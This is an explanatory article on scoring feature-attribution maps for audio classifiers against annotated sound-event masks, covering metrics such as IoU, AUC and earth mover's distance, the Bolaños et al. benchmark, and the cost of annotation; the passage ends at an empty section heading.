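# Evaluating feature-attribution explanations without ground-truth masks

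## How an attribution map is scored against a mask

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a number for how much it contributed. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or short stretches of a sound recording. Together, the numbers form an attribution map, which software usually draws as a heatmap over the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where a map could help the doctor see which part of the image led to the prediction. Developers also use these maps to look for faults in a model.

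Attribution maps can be wrong, and different techniques often disagree. Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six techniques on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two maps of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. The most direct way to judge a map is to compare it with a mask, a ground-truth reference that marks each part of the input as important or unimportant. Ordinary recordings and photographs seldom come with masks, so researchers have developed several substitutes.

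### Two ways of making a map

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, normally by returning a probability for each class. An audio classifier might take a two-second clip and return 0.9 for "dog". It learns from clips that people have labelled as a whole, without marking when the dog barks, so its output contains nothing about time. An attribution map gives a number to each stretch of the clip. High numbers at the bark suggest that the classifier responded to the bark.

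One way of making a map uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a single input value changes slightly. A gradient at the input alone can mislead. Sundararajan and Taly's group illustrate this with a one-number network, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit for an output that x alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

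IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, xᵢ is the i-th input value and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. The baseline represents the absence of a signal, such as a black image or silence. In the small network, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the rest, so the integral is 0.5. The credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole rise in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

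In *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, Dumpis and Virtanen (2026) applied integrated gradients to ten-second clips, using silence as the baseline and 50 steps to approximate the integral. Each clip has 320,000 samples, and the method gives one signed attribution per sample. They averaged the absolute values within each 100 ms window to get a map over time.

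Attributions depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey's example is a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets an attribution of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the second input gets all of the attribution because it is the only one that changes from the baseline. Neither map is wrong, since they compare the input with different baselines.

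The other common way needs only the classifier's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple, readable model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, describe the procedure for sound. They cut a clip into segments of 100 ms, replace a random selection of the segments with silence or noise, and run the classifier on the result. They repeat this about 3,000 times and record which segments were present and how confident the classifier was, measured as the log-odds log(P/(1 − P)) of the class. Then they train a second model, the surrogate, to predict that confidence from the list of segments present. In the simplest case the surrogate is a sum:

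g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

The value zᵢ is 1 if segment i was present and 0 if it was not, and the coefficient φᵢ is that segment's attribution. LIME gives more weight in the fit to versions that resemble the original clip.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the same sum but fixes its coefficients with a rule from game theory, the Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

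The sum runs over every set S of segments that leaves out segment i, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the segments in S are present. The same value comes from adding the segments one at a time, recording how much the output changes when segment i is added, and averaging over all orders. A clip of 20 segments has 2²⁰ possible sets, a little over a million, so practitioners estimate the values from a sample. The usual estimator, KernelSHAP, fits the sum g(z) with weights that depend on how many segments a version keeps. For 20 segments, a version that keeps one segment gets a weight of 0.05 and a version that keeps ten gets about one millionth. If the fit includes every possible version, the coefficients equal the Shapley values exactly.

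### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map can agree with a mask without describing the model correctly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that many evaluations conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in practice means how well it matches what they expect to matter.

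Suppose a dog classifier was trained on clips in which every dog barked outdoors, and it responds to the sound of the wind. A faithful map would highlight the wind and score badly against a mask of the bark, while a map that highlights the bark would get a perfect score but mislead the reader about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg give a higher-stakes example, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model works. They recommend that tests of faithfulness use no human-made reference, because such references reflect people's views about what the model should do, and because a model's wrong predictions need explaining as much as its right ones.

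Sarpong and Commey make the same objection to localisation metrics, which compare a map with marked regions. A map can overlap perfectly with a human-drawn box while the model relies on something outside it. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, in which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. The network may have used the leaf, and if so, a metric based on the butterfly's box would penalise a correct map.

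How much this matters depends on where the mask came from. The VXAI catalogue of evaluation methods, hosted by the German research centre DFKI, sorts masks by origin. If the process that generated the data fixes which features determine the label, comparing the map with the mask can test faithfulness (called fidelity in the catalogue). If people drew the mask, the comparison tests plausibility.

*ICE* (2026) provides some direct evidence that overlap with human annotations is a poor guide to faithfulness. It compared the words that attribution techniques highlighted for several language models with the words that human annotators had marked. The correlation between this overlap and a separate faithfulness score was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 examples per model, the study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.14 or more, so a weak link remains possible.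 The result also comes from a single collection of short texts and may not apply to sounds, because it is clearer where a bark starts and ends than which words justify a judgement about a text.

### The scores on one invented clip

For example, a two-second clip is cut into 20 segments of 100 ms. A dog barks from 0.5 to 0.9 seconds, so the mask M contains segments 6 to 9. An attribution technique returns the following map, whose scores add up to 1.

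| Segment | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 15 | all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| In the mask | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Most of the importance falls on the start of the bark, some just after it, and some on an unrelated moment half a second later.

The pointing game uses only the highest point of the map, which scores a hit if it lies on the object and a miss otherwise. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the game for photographs in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*.

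Pointing accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

In the clip, the map's peak is in segment 6, so it counts as a hit. The rest of the map doesn't affect the result. Zhang and colleagues wanted a test that didn't require a map to cover the whole object, and they widened each marked region by 15 pixels so that coarse maps could also score well. They also tried a control that always points at the centre of the picture. It scored 69.5% on one standard photo collection, where large central objects are common, and 27.7% on another with more crowded pictures. A pointing score therefore needs to be reported with the score of such a control.

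Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions, so the evaluator must first choose a cut-off that turns the attribution map into a set H of highlighted segments.

IoU = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

The numerator counts the segments in both sets and the denominator counts the segments in at least one. If H is the four highest segments (6, 7, 10 and 15), two of them are in the mask and the two sets together cover six segments, so IoU is 2/6, or 0.33. The cut-off has a large effect on IoU. For the same map, keeping only the top segment gives 0.25, keeping the top three gives 0.40, and keeping every segment above zero gives 0.67.

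Dumpis and Virtanen measured this effect on real maps by trying every percentile from 1 to 99 as the cut-off. Integrated gradients reached its best mean IoU, 0.39, at the 56th percentile, against 0.34 at the 80th, a common default. A detector they trained on exact event times peaked at 0.65, at the 28th percentile. In their main comparison, however, that detector scores only 0.45, so integrated gradients looks much closer to it than in the full sweep. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which scores maps over text, handles the problem by reporting IoU, precision and recall at five cut-offs, from the top 10% to the top 50% of features, along with an area score that needs no cut-off.

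IoU also favours maps that fill the whole marked region. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their technique, one of which highlighted only the most distinctive part of an object. That version scored higher in the pointing game on the first photo collection, with 85.1% against 79.3%. On a third collection, they drew boxes around the highlighted areas and required an IoU of 0.5 with the true box. There, the same version was wrong 57.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the other version.

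Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, first set out two scores meant to avoid this, as part of a benchmark of computer-drawn scenes. With sᵢ for the attribution of part i, relevance mass accuracy is the share of all attribution that falls inside the mask:

Mass accuracy = (sum of sᵢ inside M) / (sum of all sᵢ)

In the clip it is 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.70. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top-scoring parts as the mask has parts, K in number, and finds the share of them inside the mask:

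Rank accuracy = |top K ∩ M| / K

Here K is 4. Of segments 6, 7, 10 and 15, two are in the mask, and rank accuracy is 0.50.

Mass accuracy behaves as Arras and colleagues intended. A map with all its weight on segment 6 would score 1.00, which is right if the classifier needs only the start of a bark. Rank accuracy still depends on the extent of the mask, because the same map has only one segment above zero and the software has to fill three more places from the 19 segments tied at zero. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for a technique that draws a compact outline around the evidence. On one set of photographs and one network, integrated gradients had slightly higher rank accuracy (0.492 against 0.481), but the compact outlines had much higher mass accuracy (0.652 against 0.484).

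Computing either score requires deciding how to treat negative attributions, which mark parts that lowered the output. If segment 15 had an attribution of −0.20, using absolute values would leave mass accuracy at 0.70, while dropping the negative value would raise it to 0.70/0.80, or 0.88. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of reducing colour images to one positive number per pixel and reported the best result for each technique.

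The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, removes the cut-off by covering all of them. The ROC curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of marked segments above it against the share of unmarked segments above it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen marked segment outscores a randomly chosen unmarked one, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (marked segments × unmarked segments)

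The clip has 4 × 16 = 64 pairs of one marked and one unmarked segment. Segment 6 scores higher than all 16 unmarked segments. Segment 7 scores higher than 15 of them and ties with the other, segment 15. The tie counts as half, which makes 15.5. Segments 8 and 9 each score higher than the 14 unmarked segments at zero. The total is 59.5, and 59.5/64 is 0.93.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If segment 15's score rose from 0.20 to 0.39, AUC would slip to 0.92, while mass accuracy would fall to 0.59.

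For sound, Bolaños and colleagues average AUC over clips in which the event occurs and the classifier detected it. Since real events do not start on a segment boundary, they label a segment 1 if more than 90 ms of it overlaps the event and 0 if none does, and they leave out the rest. If the bark had started 30 ms later, segment 6, the highest-scoring segment in the clip, would have held only 70 ms of it. The rule would then exclude that segment, and AUC would be 0.91.

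None of these overlap metrics depends on how far a misplaced score lies from the bark. The earth mover's distance does. It treats the map as piles of earth and the mask as holes to fill, and it is the least total work, amount times distance, that moves one into the other. Both must first add up to 1, so each of the four marked segments has room for 0.25. Along a single time axis there is a short formula, in which A(t) and B(t) are the running totals of the map and the mask up to segment t:

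EMD = Σₜ |A(t) − B(t)|

At segments 6 to 9, the map's running total is 0.40, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and the mask's is 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. The gaps are 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30. The map's total stays at 0.80 from segment 10 to segment 14, so the gap is 0.20 in each of those five segments. At segment 15 both totals reach 1. The gaps sum to 1.65 segments, or 165 ms. Moving the stray 0.20 from segment 15 to segment 20 would raise the sum to 2.65 segments without changing any other score.

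*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a benchmark of small synthetic images, turns the distance into a score by dividing it by the greatest possible distance between two parts and subtracting the result from 1, so higher is better. The ends of the clip are 19 segments apart, so the bark map gets 1 − 1.65/19 = 0.91. That is less impressive than it sounds, since a map with the same value in every segment gets 0.76. The distance also penalises a map that covers only part of the mask. A map with all its weight on segment 6 would have a distance of 1.50 segments, nearly as large as the 1.65 for the original map, which has 0.30 of its weight outside the bark. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and therefore also report mass accuracy.

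### What each score needs from the mask

The table lists what each score requires and the result it gives for the bark map, for a map with the same value in every segment and ties broken at random, and for the bark map when an annotator draws the mask 100 ms wider on each side.

| Score | Cut-off | Needed from the mask | Bark map | Uniform map | Bark map, wider mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | none | a region that contains what matters | hit | hit 1 time in 5 | hit |
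| IoU, top four segments | chosen by the evaluator | exact outline | 0.33 | 0.12 on average | 0.43 |
| Mass accuracy | none | a region that contains what matters | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rank accuracy | set by the mask's size | exact size | 0.50 | 0.20 on average | 0.83 |
| AUC | none | outline, and a rule for segments at the edge | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Earth mover's distance | none | exact outline | 1.65 segments | 4.60 segments | 1.48 segments |

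Two careful annotators could easily differ by 100 ms at each end. Widening the mask by that much raises rank accuracy from 0.50 to 0.83, because the larger K includes the faint scores of segments 8 and 9 and the wider mask covers segment 10. AUC falls because the wider mask also covers segment 5, which has a score of zero. The pointing game and mass accuracy are the easiest to annotate for, because the annotator only has to make sure that the region includes everything the classifier might have used. However, neither can fall when the mask grows, and a mask over the whole clip would give any map a perfect result. A mass accuracy of 0.70 therefore has to be compared with the share of the clip that the mask covers, which is 0.20 for the bark.

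## The case for using annotated events as the reference

A perfect mask would mark the parts of a recording that a particular model used, but nobody can identify those parts by listening. Bolaños and colleagues point out that people can usually tell whether a clip contains a dog but may struggle to say which moments led them to that answer, and that two models may rely on different moments of the same clip. Their 2025 benchmark avoids this problem by choosing tasks whose answer depends on a sound event, such as a bark or a spoken word, and using the event's start and end times as the mask.

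The annotated event is an exact mask only if the model uses all of it and nothing else. Bolaños and her co-authors think it is reasonable to assume, for the tasks they chose, that the model uses nothing outside the event. They do not expect it to use the whole event, because a classifier may need only part of it. They argue that a mask that is too large still works for comparing explanation techniques. A developer choosing between LIME and SHAP needs to know which does better, and a score that is too low for both does not change the choice.

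### Six techniques and five sets of clips

For each clip, the team makes altered copies and fits a surrogate model to the classifier's outputs, as described in the previous section. Each copy loses 20%, 30% or 40% of its 100 ms segments, in blocks of one, three or five segments at random positions. In a ten-second clip, the software may remove half-second blocks until at least 20 of the 100 segments are gone. It fills the gaps with either silence or random noise of varying loudness.

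The benchmark compares three kinds of surrogate. Linear regression uses the weighted sum g(z) from the previous section and corresponds to LIME. The team left out LIME's extra weight for copies close to the original because it made no difference. SHAP uses the same sum with its own weights. Standard SHAP also forces the sum to match the classifier's output for a completely blank clip. Bolaños and her co-authors dropped that condition because it made the results much worse, so they did not test standard SHAP.

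The remaining surrogate is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each predict the log-odds through a series of yes-or-no tests of which segments are present. A segment's importance is the total improvement in prediction from the tests on that segment. Unlike a sum, which gives each segment a fixed contribution whatever else is present, a forest can also represent combinations, such as a word that the classifier recognises only when all its segments are present. But forest importances are never negative, so a sound that lowered the classifier's confidence can also get a high importance.

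Three surrogates and two fills make six techniques, each scored by its average AUC on a set of clips.

| Set | What the classifier does | Where the event times come from | Clips scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken word | detects the word "little" in a sentence | software that aligns a transcript with the audio | 50 |
| Drums | counts the kicks in a sequence of ten drum hits | the recipe for each sequence | 50 |
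| Music | detects music | human annotators | 52 |
| Speech | detects speech | human annotators | 71 |
| Dog | detects dog sounds | human annotators | 44 |

The sentences come from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The team trained a classifier on 500 sentences that contain "little" and 500 that do not, without labels for where the word occurred, and it reached 82% accuracy. They also generated 6,000 drum sequences with zero to five kicks each, and the trained model counted the kicks correctly 97% of the time. The music, speech and dog clips come from AudioSet, Google's collection of ten-second excerpts from online videos. An existing network that detects 527 kinds of sound classified all three.

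The times for the spoken word come from the Montreal Forced Aligner and are precise enough for 100 ms segments. *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026) compared the aligner's output with hand-corrected boundaries on a standard collection of read English. The average error at word boundaries was 28 ms for the first version and 20 ms for the best current one.

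The AudioSet times are less certain. For *The Benefit Of Temporally-Strong Labels In Audio Event Classification*, Hershey, Ellis and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to mark every sound they heard as a region on a spectrogram, a picture of a sound's frequencies over time. A second annotator reviewed each clip. Based on informal spot-checks, the team judged the times precise to about 0.1 seconds, but they did not measure how well annotators agreed. A marked start or end time could therefore be off by a whole segment. Annotators also missed some events. In one of the benchmark's dog clips, an explanation highlighted a bark that nobody had marked, so some low scores may reflect errors in the reference.

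### Finding events without having learned their times

All six techniques scored well above 0.5, the result for random maps, on every set. On the spoken word, every technique had an average AUC of almost 1.0, so nearly every segment of "little" outscored nearly every other segment in the sentence, although the classifier was never given the word's position. Bolaños and colleagues conclude that a perfect score is possible, so a low score on another set needs an explanation. They also conclude that the classifier seems to need the full word, presumably to tell it apart from similar ones.

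They also suggest that explanations could work as time-aligners. A developer would train a classifier on easy-to-collect labels for whole clips, then read the event times off its attribution maps. Results from Dumpis and Virtanen give this some support. Their integrated gradients maps had a mean IoU of 0.39, close to the 0.42 of a detector that also learned from whole-clip labels but was built to score each moment. Random maps got 0.19, and maps based on loudness got 0.16. The map's highest point was less reliable, falling inside the event in 82.6% of cases, compared with 97.3% for the detector.

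The random forest was the best surrogate on all five sets, which suggests that a simple sum misses interactions between segments. Noise was the best fill for the drums, and silence was the best for all three AudioSet sets. Bolaños and her co-authors suspect that the right fill depends on the classifier, since one classifier handled all the AudioSet clips, but they did not test this. The spoken-word set is of little use for choosing between techniques because they all score nearly the same on it.

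### Masks that are too generous

Scores were lower on the drums and the AudioSet clips than on the spoken word, possibly because the classifiers needed only part of each event. A correct map would then lose points for leaving out the rest. Dumpis and Virtanen saw signs of this with speech. Their classifier detected whether a clip contained speech with an F1 score of 0.95 (1 is perfect), but the overlap between its maps and the speech was only 0.32. The classifier keeps only its strongest response over time, so the maps may have picked out a few telling moments in each stretch of speech.

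A drum hit has most of its energy at the start and then fades, so the end of each marked region is close to silence. Bolaños and colleagues repeatedly recomputed the AUC, each time leaving out more of the end of each region. When only the first 0.25 seconds of each kick remained, the best technique's AUC was very close to 1.0, so its lower score on the full regions was mostly due to the mask. The six techniques ranked in the same order throughout.

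The same effect appears in the invented bark clip from the previous section. If the classifier needed only the first 200 ms of the bark, segments 8 and 9 would drop out of the calculation and the map's AUC would rise from 0.93 to 0.98.

The unchanged order is the main support for using events as the reference. Bolaños and her co-authors conclude that AUC can rank techniques and help tune their settings as long as the important parts lie somewhere inside the marked regions. They add that other models and datasets need testing.

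The order of the techniques can change with the choice of mask. Suppose one technique divides all its weight equally between segments 6 and 7 of the bark clip. Another blurs its map, with 0.175 on each of the four bark segments and 0.30 on segment 10, just after the bark. Against the first 200 ms, the precise map gets an AUC of 1.00 and the blurred map gets 0.94. Against the whole bark, the blurred map still gets 0.94 but the precise map drops to 0.75, so the wider mask favors the worse map. The six techniques in the drum test all learn from the same kind of altered copies, so they may blur their maps to a similar degree. A comparison with a very different technique, such as integrated gradients, might be less stable.

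### Comparison with a score that needs no mask

Annotated events are useful as a reference because a score that doesn't use a mask can rank attribution methods differently. The usual score of this kind is faithfulness, which measures how far the classifier's log-odds fall when a developer blanks out the segments that a map ranks highest. Bolaños and colleagues computed it with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of segments removed, and it disagreed with AUC, which is computed against the annotated events. On the drums, SHAP came first on faithfulness and last on AUC.

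The detailed results on the project's website show that the faithfulness ranking also changed with the percentage of segments removed. For the drums, SHAP with noise ranked first when the top 1% or 10% of segments were removed, linear regression with silence ranked first at 5%, and the random forest with noise ranked first at 20%. The random forest with noise also ranked first by AUC. For dog sounds and music, no percentage reproduced the AUC ranking. For the spoken word, the faithfulness score strongly favoured silence over noise as a fill, although both gave nearly perfect maps by AUC.

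The team attributes the disagreement to removing a fixed percentage of each clip, which seldom matches the length of the event. If a word lasts half a second and the test removes only the 0.2 seconds the map ranks highest, the classifier may still recognise the word from the rest. Its output then barely changes, and a correct map gets a poor score. To check this, they removed exactly as much of each clip as the event occupied, and the faithfulness ranking for the drums moved much closer to the AUC ranking. On the AudioSet clips, however, the adjusted score still ranked linear regression above the random forest, so the length of the event explains only part of the disagreement.

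When two scores disagree, you can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. Bolaños and her co-authors looked at six drum clips where the scores conflicted and found that AUC matched their impression of the maps. This is weak evidence, because they viewed each map with the marked events coloured in, and anyone who judges a map by how well it fits the coloured regions is applying the same standard as AUC.

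Earlier theoretical work on suppressor variables provides a better argument for using annotated events as the reference. These variables are features that contain no information about the answer by themselves but help a model cancel noise in another feature. For example, one microphone might record a voice and a fan while another records only the fan. A classifier could subtract the second recording from the first. Removing the fan recording would change the output, so a map that highlights it would get a better faithfulness score, even though the recording contains nothing about the voice.

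Whether that reward is a mistake depends on what an explanation is for. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, the fan recording is part of how the classifier reached its output, so a map should include it. Bolaños and her co-authors want a map to show where the information about the class is. Event times fit that purpose better than they fit the definition of faithfulness. They also have the advantage of coming from outside the test. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe faithfulness evaluation without a ground truth as circular, since it rewards maps made with the same fill as the test.

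### Coughs in happy speech

In a further experiment, Bolaños and colleagues took IEMOCAP, a collection of acted emotional conversations, and added a cough at a random point in every utterance labelled "happy". They trained a classifier on these recordings to recognise four emotions. Its AUC for "happy" was 0.943, against 0.761 for the same kind of classifier trained on the original recordings. The increase shows, without any explanation technique, that the classifier had learned to use the coughs.

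A classifier that relies on an unintended cue shows a Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's unintended cues. The team used the random forest with silence to explain the classifier's outputs and compared the maps with the positions of the coughs, which gave an average AUC of 0.92. In one utterance, the map for the classifier trained on coughs peaked at the cough, while the map for the ordinary classifier peaked at the word "great" and gave less weight to "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful". The other examples on the project's website, under the title *uncover cleverhans*, follow the same pattern.

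The cough experiment is stronger evidence than the five main sets because its mask marks something the classifier demonstrably used. It also shows how much the result depends on choosing the right event, since a mask of the happy words would have given the same maps a poor score. A developer who did not know about the coughs could not have drawn the right mask, but could have discovered them by listening to the audio at the maps' peaks.

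Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, repeated the test with sounds that occur together naturally in AudioSet. They trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They measured recall as the share of clips labeled correctly, averaged over clips with and without the target sound. Recall fell significantly in four of the five pairs when the second sound was absent. It fell most for the sound of liquids, from 0.85 to 0.58 in clips without a woman's voice.

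To see whether explanations would reveal this, they kept the 10% of segments in each clip that the random forest ranked highest, silenced the rest, and had six audio-language models, which answer questions about sound in ordinary text, describe what was left. They used another language model to condense the descriptions into a few concepts per class, and kept the concepts that at least three of the six models supported. For three of the four learned shortcuts, the concepts included the second sound. For birds recorded in wind, the only result was a vague "continuous sound".

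These classifiers, like the invented dog classifier that responded to the wind, break the assumption that the evidence lies inside the marked event. The team built the training data so that the second sound was always present, but a classifier trained on all of AudioSet probably relies less on such cues. Nobody has measured how much less for the speech, music and dog clips in the benchmark.

### Clips that the benchmark leaves out

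Bolaños and colleagues left out the clips in which the classifier missed the event, as well as the lower-scoring half of the AudioSet clips, where the task was harder. They reasoned that a classifier that gives a wrong answer may have used sounds outside the event, which would make the event times the wrong reference. But this filter removes the clips most likely to break the assumption that the classifier relies on the event, so the results cannot test that assumption. Only 44 to 71 clips remain per set, and they are probably easier than average. The benchmark also doesn't cover wrong predictions, which are often the ones a developer most wants to explain.

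Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, extended the approach to wrong answers. They mixed 10-second scenes from separate recordings, so they knew when every sound occurred, and asked five audio-language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether one sound came before another. They used the events each question was about as the reference, and counted an answer as grounded if those events got more attribution per second than the clip as a whole. Depending on the model, 66.6% to 72.5% of wrong answers were grounded, and the researchers concluded that the models usually find the right sounds and then misinterpret them.

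That conclusion depends on a low bar, since any attribution above the clip's average counts as grounded. The share of grounded answers was also about the same when right and wrong answers were counted together (69% to 73%), so grounding is weak evidence that an answer is correct. The estimates for single clips are rough, and Morais and her co-authors limit their claims to averages over thousands of questions.

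Researchers agree less on what a good match with event times proves. In *What Did the MLLM Hear?*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) compared their technique with ten others on four collections with event times, including 14,045 AudioSet clips. They treat the match as a measure of plausibility and say it does not show that the model relied on the highlighted sound. To test that, they deleted the highlighted sound and checked whether the model still mentioned the event in its description.

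Bolaños and her co-authors call the event times a proxy, and claim only that AUC against them is good enough to develop and compare techniques on tasks where such times exist. They accept that this requirement rules out most datasets. Developers who want to explain a classifier on recordings without event times would have to choose a technique using the benchmark and hope that the choice carries over. The random forest is a reasonable candidate because it came first on all five sets. The fill is harder to choose in advance because the best one for the drums was not the best for AudioSet.

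## Why most real recordings have no usable mask

Event times work as masks for barks, drum hits and spoken words because these sounds have a clear start and end that somebody has marked. In most recordings, either the sounds have no clear start and end or nobody has marked them. More annotators or better software would supply missing marks, but when the evidence has no clear start and end, or depends on which model is in use, an annotator wouldn't know what to mark even with unlimited time.

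### The cost of marking times

An annotator can label a ten-second clip "dog" after hearing it once, but has to replay it several times to find where each bark begins and ends. For *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated robot videos, annotators watched each clip once for the gist and again for possible events. They then went through every event at reduced speed to set its boundaries to within 0.1 seconds, and wrote a description. One such pass took about 24 times as long as the clip. Annotating all 914 clips took about 456 hours, or half an hour each, including training, a second independent pass and time to settle disagreements.

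At the speed of the robot videos, marking the 1.8 million training clips of AudioSet once would take about 120,000 hours. Sound is probably quicker to mark than video, because a spectrogram shows the whole clip at once. Hershey and colleagues had annotators mark times in about 67,000 of those clips, or 4%. They also merged all musical instruments and genres into one label, "music", because marking every instrument in an ensemble would have taken too much work.

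Annotators also disagree about when sounds occur, even when they agree about which sounds are present. For *RealDESED* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2026), 652 people recorded everyday sounds in their homes, such as footsteps and running water, and 645 annotators marked when each sound occurred. Two annotators' lists of the sounds in the same recording had an average IoU of 0.875, but the times they marked for the same sound had an average IoU of only 0.694. The overlap covered 92.9% of the shorter marking, so one annotator's marking usually lay almost entirely inside the other's. Their disagreements were mostly about where the sound began or ended, or whether a pause belonged to it.

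After a review, the average IoU of the marked times rose to 0.862. The reviewers compared the markings and corrected them, so this figure does not measure independent agreement. Hershey et al. tried up to five rounds of review on AudioSet but rarely reached full consensus, so they settled for one round.

More annotators per clip would help, so for sounds like these the main obstacle is the cost of annotation. Schmid and colleagues trained one sound detector on a single annotator's markings for each recording and another on an average of all the markings, weighted toward annotators who usually agreed with the others. The detector trained on the average did better, scoring 0.532 against 0.503 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. An evaluator could use the same kind of average as a mask, in which each segment counts in proportion to how many annotators marked it.

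### A disagreement of one segment

Small timing differences can change the scores a lot. In the invented bark clip, annotator A marked segments 6 to 9. Suppose annotator B hears the bark start and end 100 ms later and marks segments 7 to 10. The two masks share three segments and together cover five, so their IoU is 0.60, somewhat below the average for the unreviewed home recordings.

Annotator C marks only segments 7 to 9. This mask lies entirely inside A's, with an IoU of 0.75, so A and C agree more closely than pairs of annotators did on average for the home recordings. The table gives the scores of the same attribution map against all three masks.

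| Score | A: segments 6–9 | B: segments 7–10 | C: segments 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss | miss |
| IoU, top four segments | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Earth mover's distance | 1.65 segments | 1.95 segments | 1.98 segments |

Most of the change comes from segment 6, which has 0.40 of the map's weight and lies outside the masks of B and C. IoU and rank accuracy are the same for A and B only because B's mask has segment 10 in place of segment 6, and both are among the map's top four. For a sound with a loud start, such as a drum hit, a map is likely to peak at the edge that annotators find hard to place.

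Averaging over many clips evens out chance errors, but imprecise masks still tend to favour blurred maps over sharp ones. A blurred map that spreads its weight evenly over segments 5 to 11 has a mass accuracy of 4/7, or 0.57, under both A's mask and B's. The original map scores 0.70 under A's mask and 0.40 under B's.

### Labels for a whole recording

A label such as "happy", "asthma" or "synthetic" applies to a whole recording and does not mark where in it the evidence lies. In *Finding Emotions Where They Belong*, Mohamed, Hansen and Tan (2026) inspected two standard collections of emotional speech, IEMOCAP and MELD, and found that many recordings with a single emotion label contain several speakers, overlapping speech, background laughter or no speech at all. MELD comes from the sitcom *Friends*, and a classifier could learn to recognise emotions from the laugh track.

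Mohamed and his co-authors wanted to attach a time to each emotion, but marking exactly when an emotional expression starts and ends would have taken too much human effort at the scale they needed. Instead, they used software to find the speech and gave each stretch of speech one emotion. These times are good enough to separate one speaker's anger from another's happiness, but they are much less useful for testing explanations. If one person talks throughout a clip, the mask covers nearly the whole clip, and almost any attribution map gets a high mass accuracy.

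Cost is only part of the difficulty. Researchers have marked by hand exactly when emotions occur in a smaller collection, the Zaion Emotion Dataset. Those times show when a voice sounds sad, but a classifier may have detected the sadness from something else. A voice can also sound sad because it is lower or slower than usual for that speaker. To describe a speaker's tone, Mohamed and colleagues compared each stretch of speech with the same person's typical pitch, loudness and pace. A mask of a single passage leaves out the speech it is compared with.

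For synthetic speech, people don't know what to look for. In *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024) first trained a classifier to detect a short burst of noise that they had added to recordings of read speech. The attribution map clearly highlighted the burst, and anyone could check it against the known times. The team then trained classifiers to distinguish real speech from the output of two speech generators. These classifiers were nearly 100% accurate, but their attribution maps did not single out any clear object, and the team could not tell what the maps meant or whether they were faithful.

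They added up the scores within each phoneme, a single speech sound such as "s", and highlighted the phonemes with the highest totals. This gives the map clear edges and makes it easier to read, but it doesn't provide a reference, because nobody knows which phonemes the classifier should have used.

### Evidence that depends on the model

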